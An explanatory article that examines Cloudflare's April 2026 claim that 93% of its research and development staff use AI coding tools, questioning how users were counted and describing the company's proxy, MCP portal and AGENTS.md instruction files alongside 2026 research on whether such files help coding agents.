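# Cloudflare's report that 93% of its research and development staff use AI coding tools

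## What Cloudflare reported in April 2026

Cloudflare is an American internet infrastructure company. Its servers sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages quickly and filtering out attacks. The company has also rented computing power to software developers for about eight years, and it sells security products that control which employees can reach which of a firm's internal systems. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $639.8 million, 34% more than a year earlier, according to results published in May (Cloudflare, 2026).

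On 20 April 2026, three Cloudflare employees, Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia, described on the company blog how their colleagues use AI to write software. *The AI engineering stack we built internally* reported that 3,683 people were "actively using" AI coding tools, which was 60% of about 6,100 employees and 93% of the research and development organization. It also reported 295 teams with some use of such tools, and 47.95 million AI requests. The opening lines give the period as the last 30 days, but a table near the end gives a longer period for the same totals. Seventeen days later, the company announced that it would cut more than 1,100 jobs, and the founders, Prince and Zatlyn, in *Building for the future*, pointed to the growth of AI use among its own staff.

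### The basic terms

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue almost any text it receives, including computer code. Models process and generate text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word, and model companies charge by the token.

A model on its own only produces text, and a coding agent is a program that acts on that text. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the agent program carries it out and feeds the result back as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or somebody stops it. Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) lists what most coding agents need: a file system, a command line, the version-control program git, and freedom to run other programs. One typed instruction can trigger many calls to the model, so the 47.95 million requests represent far fewer human questions.

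Programmers keep their code in repositories, which hold a piece of software's files and the history of every change to them. To change the software, an engineer, or an agent working for that engineer, edits a copy and opens a merge request, which is a proposal to bring the edits into the shared version. (GitHub, the largest public site for code, calls this a pull request.) A continuous integration service then automatically builds the software with the proposed change and runs its tests. Usually a colleague also reviews the change, and this step causes delays. Cloudflare's companion post of the same day, *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), opens with a familiar situation in which a merge request sits in a queue until a reviewer interrupts other work to read it. Writing code faster lengthens that queue unless review speeds up too, and a good part of what Cloudflare built is for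 review.

### The authors and the occasion

All three authors are responsible for the system they describe. Ayush Thakur built two of its parts, Scott Roe-Meschke manages the Developer Productivity team that took over the long-term work, and Rajesh Bhatia leads the wider Productivity Platform function. They know the system unusually well, but they also have a strong reason to present it favorably.

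On 12 April, Cloudflare opened Agents Week, the first of its "innovation weeks" of product announcements to be devoted to agents. It argued that the existing cloud suits applications that each serve many users, whereas every agent needs its own computing environment, so demand will exceed supply by orders of magnitude. In the opening post, it estimated that if more than 100 million American knowledge workers each had an assistant, with about 15% of them active at once, the country would need capacity for roughly 24 million simultaneous sessions. But 15% of 100 million is 15 million. Reaching 24 million would take 160 million workers, which is about everyone in the United States with a job, so the estimate is perhaps best taken as a sales illustration.

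Lu and Wang (2026), in *Building the agentic cloud*, listed 27 announcements from the week and promised a few more posts, one of which was the April report. Thakur and colleagues say they published it "to close out Agents Week" because their internal system runs on the products that Cloudflare was launching or improving that week. A table near the top pairs each part of the system with the product underneath it. Customers can get all of these products from Cloudflare except Backstage, an open-source catalog of a company's software that Spotify originally built. The post ends with a command that installs a starter project on Cloudflare's platform. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare expands Agent Cloud with new tools to build and scale AI* (2026) described the week's first launches as a way to move agents from demonstrations on laptops to dependable large-scale use. The April report supports that pitch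 with the example of a company of 6,100 people that already works this way.

This is also a long-standing practice at Cloudflare. Brendan Irvine-Broque, a director of product, told Zigler in *How Cloudflare adopted MCP and made it enterprise-ready* that the company builds first for itself, as "customer zero", and that he would not feel comfortable recommending a product his own company hardly used. Jones, Samborski and Liao write in *Everything we launched during Agents Week* that at a second Agents Week, in August 2026, Cloudflare also released as open source the AI workspace it had made for its own staff.

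Cloudflare is well placed to count requests because it routes its AI traffic through its own logging system. Its commercial interest is more likely to have influenced what it chose to count and how it explained the results than the counts themselves.

### What Cloudflare built and what it did not

The sentence containing the 93% figure is easy to misread. It refers to "AI coding tools powered by infrastructure we built on our own platform", so a hasty reader may think that Cloudflare wrote the coding tools or that the models run on its machines. Cloudflare's blog summary of the post makes the second misreading more likely with the phrase "inference running on Workers AI, serving more than 3,683 internal users". Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, and Workers AI is Cloudflare's service for running models on its own hardware, using models that their makers have published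 for anyone to run.

Thakur and colleagues name two coding tools, both made outside Cloudflare. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent, and Windsurf is a commercial code editor. OpenCode accounted for more than sixty times as many messages at Cloudflare as Windsurf. In the report's breakdown by provider, about 91% of model requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and roughly 9% went to Cloudflare's own Workers AI. Thakur and colleagues expect the Workers AI share to grow, but acknowledge that outside models handle most of the complex work for now.

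Cloudflare built the software that connects the coding agents to the models and to its internal systems. An engineer signs in once with their usual company login, and a small Cloudflare program then sets up the coding agent and passes its requests to the model companies through AI Gateway, the Cloudflare product that routes and logs them. Other parts connect the agents to internal systems such as the ticket tracker, give them a description of each repository, and check the code they produce. The automated code reviewer is itself OpenCode with Cloudflare's instructions and coordination added.

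The authors write that "none of these pieces are especially novel on their own" and attribute the difference to "the wiring". On that reading, the 93% is evidence of how widely one company's engineers adopted models and tools, mostly from other firms, after a central team had made them easy to reach. It is much weaker evidence that a company can do without the large model makers, since nine in ten requests still went to them.

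### From a login library to a company-wide system

Cloudflare's engineers had written serious code with AI before this system existed. In the best-documented case, from March 2025, senior engineer Kenton Varda published a library for OAuth, the standard by which one application gets limited permission to act for a user inside another. Mistakes in such code can let intruders in, so it was an unlikely place to try out a language model. Varda had been a skeptic, and he recalls in the notes Cloudflare distributes with the library that he started for fun, expecting to laugh at terrible code. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the library, and security specialists then checked every line against the published standards.

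In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, Varda later estimated that the library took a few days with AI and would have taken a few weeks, perhaps months, to write by hand. But he called it a "pretty ideal use case" because it involved a well-known standard on a well-known platform with a clear specification. When he tried AI on the Workers Runtime, the core program that runs customers' code and one he knows intimately, it generally did not save him much time. Colleagues who knew that code less well told him AI had helped them a lot, and he found it very useful for finding his way around other people's code.

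The company then found a use for the library in its work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic had introduced for connecting models to outside tools and data. Cloudflare's teams were experimenting with MCP in early 2025. An MCP server is a program that gives a connected model a set of operations, such as looking up a ticket or searching a log. According to Irvine-Broque, engineers first used their own MCP servers to debug software and investigate faults, which requires an agent to read data but not change it.

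Around May 2025, eleven months before the April report, the company pulled engineers from several departments into a temporary team called iMARS, for Internal MCP Agent/Server Rollout Squad. Its first job was to build MCP servers for internal systems, which use Varda's library to handle permissions. The team soon found that connecting agents to these systems was not enough, because the agents kept producing changes that "looked plausible and were still wrong for the repo", as Thakur and colleagues put it. An agent might lack information such as the right command for running the tests, the team's current conventions, or which files it must leave alone. The project then expanded to include written descriptions of each repository, engineering standards in a form that agents can use, and automated review.

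Sam Rhea, Cloudflare's chief information officer, admits in *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS* (August 2026) that AI sped up engineers' work so much that the review process could not keep up, and that anyone at the company could now write bad code faster.

Rhea's history of 2025 differs somewhat from the April report. Thakur and colleagues describe a major project, under way since the spring, to work AI into all of the company's engineering. Rhea remembers "a fairly cautious approach" for that whole year: some chat applications, some tinkering with routine code, and a general feeling that the technology was not ready to change how people worked. Within a few days at the end of the year, better models and better agent programs changed his mind. Hundreds of employees, many of them outside engineering, spent the weeks around New Year experimenting. Matthew Prince, the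 chief executive, later also described the company as cautious and placed the "tipping point" in November 2025. The accounts are compatible if a fairly small group built the infrastructure during 2025 and most of the adoption came after November.

One example of the change is a project from February 2026, in which Steve Faulkner, an engineering manager, set out to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, so that sites written for it would run easily on Cloudflare's platform. Cloudflare had tried this once before and failed. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* describes how he spent a couple of hours planning with Claude inside OpenCode, then worked task by task. He defined each task and had the model write both the code and its tests. He merged the result if the tests passed, and otherwise gave the model the error messages and let it try again. AI wrote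 almost every line of the finished product, vinext, which covers 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers. The project took more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in tokens.

Some of the model's proposed changes were wrong, and Faulkner had to correct its course regularly. He lists four conditions that made the project suitable: thorough public documentation, thousands of existing tests to copy from, a solid build tool to start from, and a model that could handle a code base of that size. He thinks the method would work much less well if any one of these were missing. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026) noted that Cloudflare labeled vinext experimental and untested at scale, although one customer was already running it on a beta version of a government site.

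Both projects had an exact specification to meet, which most everyday programming lacks. In 2025, experts read every line of Varda's library. A year later, tests and reviewing agents did most of the checking for vinext, while Faulkner directed the work. The system in the April report relies on the same kind of automatic checking on a far larger scale.

It remains unclear how much of the 93% Cloudflare owes to its own system and how much to the new models. The summary of Bhatia's 6 May 2026 interview in Background Agents' *Cloudflare's path from assisted coding to delegated engineering* (2026) credits easy defaults, one-command setup, and shared configuration, and denies that companies get such results by buying better coding tools. Rhea and Faulkner give much more weight to the models. The April report is closer to Bhatia's view, as one would expect from its authors. It credits Cloudflare's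 system for first drafts that are now usually close to ready, and adds that this "wasn't true six months ago". But six months earlier was October 2025, just before Prince and Rhea say the technology itself improved. Separating the two causes would require a comparison, for instance with teams that had the new models before they had the shared setup, and Thakur and colleagues give none.

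## Who counts as a user

The 93% is the number of people in research and development whom Cloudflare counted as users of AI coding tools, divided by the total number of people in that organization. Thakur and colleagues publish neither count. For the company as a whole, they report 3,683 users out of "approximately 6,100" employees, or 60.4%, so readers can check that percentage. It is harder to work out what a person had to do to be counted among the 3,683, and over what period.

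### What "active" could mean

Thakur and colleagues call these people "active users" and set no minimum amount of use. An active user is presumably anyone who sent at least one message to a model during the period, which is how software companies commonly count an app's monthly users.

The way the system identifies people fits this guess. The program that passes requests to AI Gateway replaces each person's email address with a permanent anonymous identifier, and only the identifier appears in the gateway's logs. Cloudflare can therefore count each person once, however many requests they send. To calculate the 93% figure for research and development, somebody presumably matched the identifiers to a staff list. A stricter count, such as people active on at least ten days, would need an additional rule, and the authors mention none. They describe this mechanism only for OpenCode, the main coding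 agent, and do not explain how they counted people who used Windsurf or both tools.

Suppose an engineer set up OpenCode in February, asked it one question, disliked the answer and never opened it again. Under the simple rule, she counts as a user just as much as a colleague who runs agents all day.

Cloudflare probably did not count engineers who never open a coding agent but receive comments from its AI reviewer, which comments on every merge request at the company. The reviewer runs on Cloudflare's build servers, and its requests would add an engineer to the total only if they carried that engineer's personal identifier, which nothing in Cloudflare's description suggests. "Using AI coding tools" would also be an odd way to describe receiving comments from one. If these engineers did count as users, the 93% would be close to trivial, since a company could reach it by switching the reviewer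 on.

The count may also miss some people. The 93% covers tools "powered by infrastructure we built", so it excludes an engineer who pastes code into a browser chatbot outside that infrastructure. It may also exclude one who prefers a different coding agent. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists Claude Code (66%) and GitHub Copilot (59%) as the most popular agents, based on a survey of more than 30,000 people reached mostly through a question-and-answer site for programmers. Thakur and colleagues name neither, although they allow for "other MCP-compatible clients" besides the two tools they name. The share of Cloudflare's developers who used some kind of AI may therefore be a little above 93%.

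The April report makes a much stronger claim further down, in a passage about access and security: "over 3,600+ internal users using AI coding tools daily". Taken literally, this means that about 98% of the people who used the tools even once in the period used them every day, which is hard to believe. In Stack Overflow's survey, 73% of developers who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. The same rate at Cloudflare would give about 2,690 daily users, or 44% of the staff, and the real rate is likely lower because many of Cloudflare's users are not developers. "Daily" seems to mean "regularly" here, and it would be a mistake to cite it as a measurement.

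### Thirty days or seventy

The April report's opening gives the period for both the 93% and the 3,683 users as "the last 30 days", but its closing table gives it as 5 February to 15 April 2026, which is 70 days.

The opening and the table give the same number of users, but one covers the last 30 days and the other covers ten weeks. This is just possible if everybody who used the tools during the ten weeks also used them in the last 30 days. But the opening and the table also give the same total of 47.95 million requests, which could be right for both periods only if nobody sent a request between 5 February and the middle of March. One of the two labels is therefore wrong, probably the 30-day one, because the table gives exact dates and separately marks other figures as covering 30 days.

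The difference matters because a count of different people can only rise as the period gets longer. Someone who uses a tool every working day is counted within the first week, but occasional users continue to be added after that. A person with a 2% chance of using the tools on any given day, or about once in seven weeks, has a 1 − 0.98ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n days, which is 45% for 30 days and 76% for 70 days. If 1,000 of Cloudflare's staff were like this, the longer period would include about 300 more of them than the shorter one, enough to raise the company-wide share from 55% to 60% without anyone using AI more.

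How much the 70-day period inflates the two published shares therefore depends on how many occasional users each group has. Research and development probably has few, so a 30-day figure might be only slightly below 93%. The 60% could be inflated more, since people in sales or finance have less reason to open a coding tool every day. The longer period also counts anyone who tried the tools in February and gave up on them, even though Cloudflare presents the result as current use.

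### Sixty percent of whom

Cloudflare has published three different counts of its people. Thakur and colleagues put the number of employees at about 6,100. Cloudflare's *Form 10-K*, the annual report that American listed companies must file, gives 5,156 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Backstage, the company's internal software catalog, lists 6,389 users. Dividing the 3,683 users of AI coding tools by these counts gives 60%, 71% and 58%, respectively.

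The first two figures differ by 944 people. Some of them may be new hires, but hiring alone would mean that the company grew by 18% in three and a half months. It seems more likely that the 6,100 figure uses a wider definition of staff. The annual report counts only full-time employees and adds that the company also engages "contractors and consultants", and the 6,100 may well include some of these. In that case 71% would be the wrong rate, because contractors who used the tools would be counted as users but not as staff. The catalog may overcount staff if it still lists people who have left or accounts that don't belong to a specific person. Of the three figures, 6,100 is the most sensible base for the company-wide share, though its makeup is unknown.

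Cloudflare has not published the number of research and development staff on which the 93% is based. It describes the organization as responsible for designing, developing, testing and delivering its network and products. One group improves existing products, an independent group builds products for new markets, and a research team works on cryptography. The passage on staff gives the number of employees outside the United States (2,452) but does not divide the workforce by department.

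The published totals still imply that research and development had at most about 3,960 people, because 93% of any larger number would exceed the 3,683 users in the whole company. For any smaller size, subtracting the users in research and development from 3,683 gives the number who worked elsewhere. If research and development had 2,500 people, about 2,325 of them were users, which leaves about 1,358 users among the other 3,600 employees, or 38%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger organization, and the sizes in its first column are assumptions.

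| People in research and development | Users there (93%) | Everyone else | Users among everyone else | Share of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,860 | 4,100 | 1,823 | 44% |
| 2,500 | 2,325 | 3,600 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 2,790 | 3,100 | 893 | 29% |

If Cloudflare's size lies in this range, between about 900 and 1,800 people outside research and development used what it calls coding tools. This fits Sam Rhea's memory that many of the employees who experimented over the New Year worked outside engineering. The word "coding" may be misleading, because an agent can also reach the ticket tracker and the company's Google documents through the same setup. A salesperson who has OpenCode search those files would presumably count as a user of AI coding tools without having written any code.

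The count of teams is similarly loose. Thakur and colleagues report 295 teams "with AI activity", and the internal catalog lists 375 teams, so about 79% were active if both numbers come from the same list. A single message from one person could be enough to make a team active, yet 80 teams were not. The catalog has about 17 people per team on average. If 60% of employees used the tools and were spread evenly, practically every team of that size would contain a user, and only about one in a hundred teams of five would have none. Either use is heavily clustered, with whole teams that do not use the tools, or the catalog contains many teams that are tiny or exist only on paper.

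### The 97% in May

On 7 May 2026, the day Cloudflare announced its job cuts, Matthew Prince put AI use "in engineering" at 97%. The four-point difference from the 93% reported for research and development staff 17 days earlier does not necessarily mean that use grew.

Engineering is probably a narrower group than research and development. An organization that designs and delivers all of a company's products is likely to employ designers, researchers and program managers as well as engineers, and engineers have the most reason to use coding tools. If 2,200 of the 2,500 people in the earlier example were engineers, and 97% of those engineers were users, that would be 2,134 people. The remaining 191 of the 2,325 users would be 64% of the other 300 staff, and the 93% and 97% figures would both be true on the same day. Prince may also have been using a different period or a wider set of tools.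 To show growth, Cloudflare would have to publish two figures for the same group, counted by the same rule over periods of equal length, and these two do not meet that standard.

### How unusual 93% is

Cloudflare counted users from logs. Unlike a survey, this method covers everyone who used the system and does not depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Most of the figures available for comparison come from surveys of volunteers.

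The closest match is from DORA, a Google Cloud research program that has studied software teams for more than a decade. Salva (2025) reported in *How are developers using AI?* that 90% of the nearly 5,000 technology professionals in DORA's 2025 survey had adopted AI. He called this a 14% increase, but it was 14 percentage points, up from 76% the previous year (TechTarget, 2025). In a talk published by IT Revolution, a speaker presenting the results said the next survey would drop the question because it had become like asking people whether they use a computer at work.

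Cloudflare's 93% is unremarkable by this comparison. It is three points higher than the DORA figure and came seven months later. The DORA figure had been rising so fast that AI use among software professionals had quite possibly passed 90% by April 2026.

Stack Overflow's annual survey gives lower figures for the share of developers using AI tools: 44% for 2023, 62% for 2024 and 79% for 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026). The 2025 figure is 11 points below that year's figure from DORA, another large survey, which suggests that the three-point gap between Cloudflare and DORA means very little. Some of the difference between the surveys must come from who answers. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), people choose to take part in the Stack Overflow survey, and the site recruits them mainly through its own pages, blog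 and email list.

The count also depends on the wording of the question, which Stack Overflow changed in 2026. Until 2025, according to Our World in Data, it asked, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", and respondents ticked the kinds they used. A programmer who uses a chatbot only to draft emails could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so this change alone may account for part of any rise between 2025 and 2026. Cloudflare's measure is closer to the old question because it covers only coding tools, but like the new one it takes no account of what people did with them.

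These questions all cover AI tools in general. Coding agents are more demanding to adopt than chatbots, and Cloudflare appears further ahead in using them. In April 2026, the same month as Cloudflare's report, Stack Overflow (2026) asked in a shorter survey, "Are you using AI agents in your work (development or otherwise)?" About 59% of respondents said they were, up from roughly 32% in 2025. Another 16% used only AI that does not act on its own, and 21% used neither. Among full-stack developers, who work on both the visible part of an application and the servers behind it, 40% used agents daily, 11% weekly and 8% monthly or less.

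That question also counts people who use agents once a month or less, so it is about as lenient as Cloudflare's presumed rule. OpenCode, Cloudflare's main tool, is an agent. If most of the 93% were using it, agent use was much more common among Cloudflare's developers than among the survey's respondents, of whom only somewhat more than half used agents.

Some of that lead is to be expected, because the survey averages over every kind of employer, including those that forbid agents or have never paid for one, whereas Cloudflare gave its whole staff a setup that takes one command. Companies also choose which figures to publish. A firm where 60% of the engineers used its tools would be unlikely to put that in the first sentence of a blog post, so the published figures of individual companies will tend to be above average. Pressure from managers could matter too. DORA's *Survey Questions* include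 one on how far people feel that using AI at work is mandatory, with answers from "Not at all" to "Extremely". Thakur and colleagues report no such measure, and 93% would mean something different in a company where people felt they had no choice.

### People, hours and code

The share of people who use AI is only one measure of "AI adoption", and other measures can give very different results in the same company. Imagine two teams of ten engineers, where each engineer produces the same amount of code. On the first team, everyone consults an agent once a week, and AI writes 10% of the code. On the second, five people refuse to use AI, and the other five have it write 90% of their code. Measured by the share of people, adoption is 100% on the first team and 50% on the second, but AI writes 45% of the second team's code, more than four times the first team's share.

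The best recent evidence on time spent again comes from the 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 30,903 people. About a third of daily users spent four hours or more a day with AI, another 24% spent two to four hours, and 26% spent one to two. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the survey's results site, reports that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. The three groups add up to about 80%, but they are shares of daily users, so the site seems to have left out the word "daily". Repeating Cloudflare's 93% as a figure for "Cloudflare employees" is the same kind of mistake, because it covers only research and development staff.

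*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 7,258 web developers estimated that AI generated about 56% of their code on average, twice the 28% of the year before. The level may well be too high, since the estimates are self-reported and an open survey about AI probably attracted people interested in it. The doubling is more informative, because it shows a change that a count of users could miss. DORA's share of people using AI had already reached 90% in 2025 and had little room to rise, while the share of each person's code generated by AI could still double within a year. A company could therefore stay at 93% for years while its engineers' work changed completely.

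The April report does not give AI's share of Cloudflare's code or break down use per person. Cloudflare could produce that breakdown quite easily, because its logs already attach a lasting identifier to each person's requests. For instance, it could count the research and development staff who used an agent on at least half of their working days. That would distinguish an engineer who asked one question in February from a colleague who works with agents all day, both of whom count equally as users in the published figure.

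## How the tools work

The anonymous identifiers in Cloudflare's logs come from a small program that sits between each engineer's computer and the models. To see how this program and the system around it work, suppose an engineer opens a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands, and asks OpenCode to fix a billing service that stops waiting too early when another service is slow to respond. A ticket describes the fault. The example is invented, but the steps are those that Thakur and colleagues describe.

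### Signing in

A new user types a single command, which tells OpenCode to log in at an internal Cloudflare address. OpenCode fetches a settings file from that address. The file contains the command for logging in. It also lists the available models, the company systems agents can reach, some ready-made agents and commands, and what agents may do by default without asking first.

OpenCode then runs the login command, and the engineer signs in as they do for everything else at Cloudflare. The sign-on service returns a token, a short piece of text that identifies the engineer and carries a digital signature so other programs can check that it is genuine. OpenCode stores the token on the engineer's computer and attaches it to every later request to a model.

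Finally, OpenCode merges the shared settings with any that the engineer already has, and the engineer's own settings override the shared ones if they conflict. Engineers can pick a different default model, add their own agents, or change the permissions for one project, so the shared permissions are closer to recommendations than rules. The rules that engineers cannot edit are on Cloudflare's side of the connection.

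The shared settings start out as text files that a build script checks and combines. When the central team publishes a new version, every new session uses it, so one deployment changes the tools for more than 3,000 people.

### The proxy and AI Gateway

The settings file makes OpenCode send its requests to a proxy, a program that passes requests on. The proxy checks the token's signature, then edits the request's headers, the lines of technical information at the top. It removes those that carry the token and the original address. It adds the real access key, which the engineer never sees, and the engineer's anonymous user ID. Then it forwards the request to AI Gateway, which logs it and passes it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Workers AI.

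The proxy passes the reply back along the same route without waiting for it to finish, so text appears on the engineer's screen as the model produces it. For the billing fault, the first reply is probably a request to open a file. OpenCode then adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends all of it through the proxy again. One fix can take dozens of these rounds.

Thakur and colleagues concede that a direct connection from OpenCode to AI Gateway would have been simpler to set up. They chose a proxy because it let them add functions later without changing anything on people's computers.

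The proxy's most obvious benefit is security, because it keeps access keys off every laptop. An access key works like a password that lets anyone who has it run models at Cloudflare's expense, and thousands of copies would be hard to protect and tedious to replace. Someone could still steal a signed token, but each token belongs to one person, so Cloudflare should be able to cancel it without disturbing anyone else.

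The user ID lets Cloudflare work out what each person's use costs. According to Cloudflare's post about spending limits, AI Gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and adds it to a running total. When the total reaches a limit, the gateway blocks further requests unless the customer has set it to switch to another model. The IDs are not fully anonymous, because the proxy keeps a table that matches each one to an email address, so Cloudflare can look up any user. The system hides users' identities from the model companies, but only in the headers, and a ticket or a comment in the code may well contain somebody's name.

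The proxy also manages the list of models. Every hour, it fetches OpenAI's current list and adds to each model's settings an instruction to OpenAI not to store the exchange, so new models get the setting within about an hour of being listed. Thakur and colleagues describe this step only for OpenAI's models, although they list control over data retention among AI Gateway's general functions.

Because everything goes through one proxy, a fault in it could cut off all the company's coding agents at once, a risk Cloudflare does not discuss in the report. The proxy also has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. An engineer's own settings take priority, so someone with a personal account at a model company could presumably point OpenCode there, unless another of Cloudflare's security products blocked the connection.

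### Company systems behind one portal

To fix the billing service, the agent needs the ticket from Jira (a program for tracking work), the error reports from Sentry, and the logs from Elasticsearch. Cloudflare connects agents to such systems through 13 MCP servers, which together offer more than 182 tools. Each tool performs a single operation, such as listing a repository's recent test runs. Other servers connect to GitLab (where Cloudflare keeps its code), Google's office programs, and the company's own system for managing releases.

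All 13 servers sit behind one portal, so an engineer signs in once and the agent needs only one address. The servers share a common design, so adding another mostly means copying an existing one and changing the system it connects to. Rhea writes that Cloudflare usually builds its own MCP server, even when a system's maker supplies one, so that it can add controls such as limits on how often people in a given role or region may call the server. One of his rules is that nobody should have more access to company data through an AI tool than they have without it.

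That rule does not stop an agent from misusing its user's legitimate access. For example, if an engineer is allowed to close tickets, their agent can close the wrong ones. In August 2026 Cloudflare released WriteGuard, which adds finer controls over risky tool calls. Jones and colleagues present it as the same tooling that Cloudflare uses itself.

Connecting so many tools takes up space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The window has to hold the instruction, the files the agent has read, and the results of every command so far. It normally also has to hold a description of every available tool, because a model can only call a tool whose name and inputs are in the window. Cloudflare's GitLab server had 34 tools, and their descriptions took up about 15,000 tokens. That is 7.5% of a 200,000-token context window, used before the engineer has asked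 anything.

This is about 440 tokens per tool. If the other tools had descriptions of similar length, all 182 would need about 80,000 tokens, or 40% of the window. The agent sends the descriptions again in every round, so over a fix that took 50 rounds it would send 750,000 tokens of GitLab descriptions alone. Model companies usually charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, so the saving in money is smaller than that total suggests, but the descriptions still take up the same room in the window.

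Cloudflare's solution is Code Mode, in which the portal shows the model only two tools instead of the full set, one for searching and one for executing code. In the billing example, the model might search for tools that deal with test runs and get back a few matching descriptions. It then writes a short program that calls the tools it needs, which the portal runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm. The model starts with only two tool descriptions in its context window, however many servers Cloudflare adds.

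The arrangement adds a step, since the model has to find a tool before it can use one, and a poor search may miss the right tool. Thakur and colleagues do not report how many tokens Code Mode saved in practice or whether agents completed more tasks with it. The case for it rests on arithmetic, and although that case is strong with 182 tools, it would be weak with five.

### How agents learn the code base

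An agent can't tell from the files in a service's repository who owns the service or which other services would break if it behaved differently. Cloudflare records this information in Backstage, its internal software catalog. The catalog has more than 16,000 entries, roughly two in five of which are people. The rest include 2,055 services, 1,302 databases and 228 programming interfaces. An agent can look up a service's owner or dependencies during a coding session through Backstage's MCP server.

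The catalog has no instructions for working inside a particular repository, and without them, agents made plausible but wrong changes early in the rollout. Cloudflare addressed this with AGENTS.md, a short file of instructions for coding agents. Many programmers outside the company also use such files. The sample in the April report has twelve entries. They give the commands for testing and checking the code, where different kinds of file belong, a reference to the company's engineering standards (the Codex), an instruction not to edit one folder of automatically generated files, and the names of the services upstream and downstream of the repository's own.

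Writing thousands of these files by hand would have taken a long time, so Cloudflare built a generator. It takes the owner and dependencies from Backstage, examines the repository to identify its language, test system and layout, and selects the standards that apply. A language model then writes the file, and the system opens a merge request so the owning team can correct it. Cloudflare has processed about 3,900 repositories this way. Thakur and colleagues say the first versions were not always right, especially for repositories with several programming languages or unusual build systems. They do not report how many teams accepted the file, or how many read it closely first.

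With these pieces, the agent can finish the billing fix. It first reads AGENTS.md, then checks the ticket and the catalog, edits the code, and runs the test command from AGENTS.md. If a test fails, it tries again. The automated reviewer then examines the result in a merge request.

### Do instruction files help?

Thakur and colleagues judged even the imperfect first files "much better than asking agents to infer everything from scratch", but they published no measurements. Several research groups ran controlled tests in 2026, all on public code, with less encouraging results.

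The most favorable early result, on speed, came from Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex (unrelated to Cloudflare's standards), recreate 124 changes from 10 public repositories, none longer than 100 lines, with and without the repository's AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell 29%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median amount of text the model wrote fell 17%. The median total token count, which also includes everything the model read, barely changed. They did not test whether the code was correct, and only checked by hand that 50 of the results were serious attempts.

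In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) did test correctness. They gave four combinations of agent and model 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real problem reports from popular Python projects, and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar repositories whose developers had written their own instruction files. An agent succeeded if its change passed the tests. Model-generated instruction files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, differences small enough to be chance, and raised the cost by 20% and 23%, which was clearly not chance. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, also within the range of chance, but did significantly better than the generated ones.

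The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used one tool for managing Python software 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it, and less than 0.01 times when the file did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of how a repository is organized did not help them reach the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise against generated files for now, and recommend that people write down only what the agent needs and cannot find elsewhere in the repository.

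A smaller experiment suggests why success rates move so little. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories, for a total of 288 runs. Claude Code solved 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri also examined runs that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent should have renewed a login before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and tried again. A list of test commands would not have prevented this poor design choice. The success rates are weak evidence because, by Khatri's calculation, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 points.

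Khatri found one instruction that seemed to help, a warning in a repository's file that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task, compared with 3.7 times without it, and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only five tasks, but the effect is plausible.

How people produce the file also seems to matter. Shepard and Albrecht (2026), in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, started with an automatically generated guide, had a model invent small bugs and try to fix them using the guide, and revised the guide wherever the attempts went wrong. A small open model solved 25.5% of SWE-bench tasks with no guide, 28.3% with the original guide and 33.0% with the revised one. The improvement came from more runs ending in a usable change. The share of those changes that were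 correct stayed at about 59%. Shepard and Albrecht limited the model to a 16,000-token context window, so their agent needed directions far more than Cloudflare's agents do.

Cloudflare's 3,900 files may still be useful. The generated files in Gloaguen's experiment came from the repository alone, so they mostly repeated what the agent could read for itself. Cloudflare's generator adds dependencies from the catalog and company standards from outside the repository. The experiment also used public Python projects, some of which the models had probably seen in training, while outside model companies are unlikely to have trained on Cloudflare's private code.

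Passing tests is a poor measure of the failure that troubled Cloudflare, because code can pass every test and still ignore the team's conventions. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this failure. Agents chose the preferred way of writing something in 33% of cases when no written standard existed, and in 100% when a written standard specified it. On this evidence, the lines in Cloudflare's files about conventions and forbidden folders are probably worth having, but the lines about where things are may waste tokens.

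### When the file is out of date

In a third condition of the same experiment, the written standard recommended the worse practice, and agents chose the preferred one in 0% of cases. Agents with no standard chose it a third of the time, which supports the warning in the April report that an outdated AGENTS.md "can be worse than no file at all".

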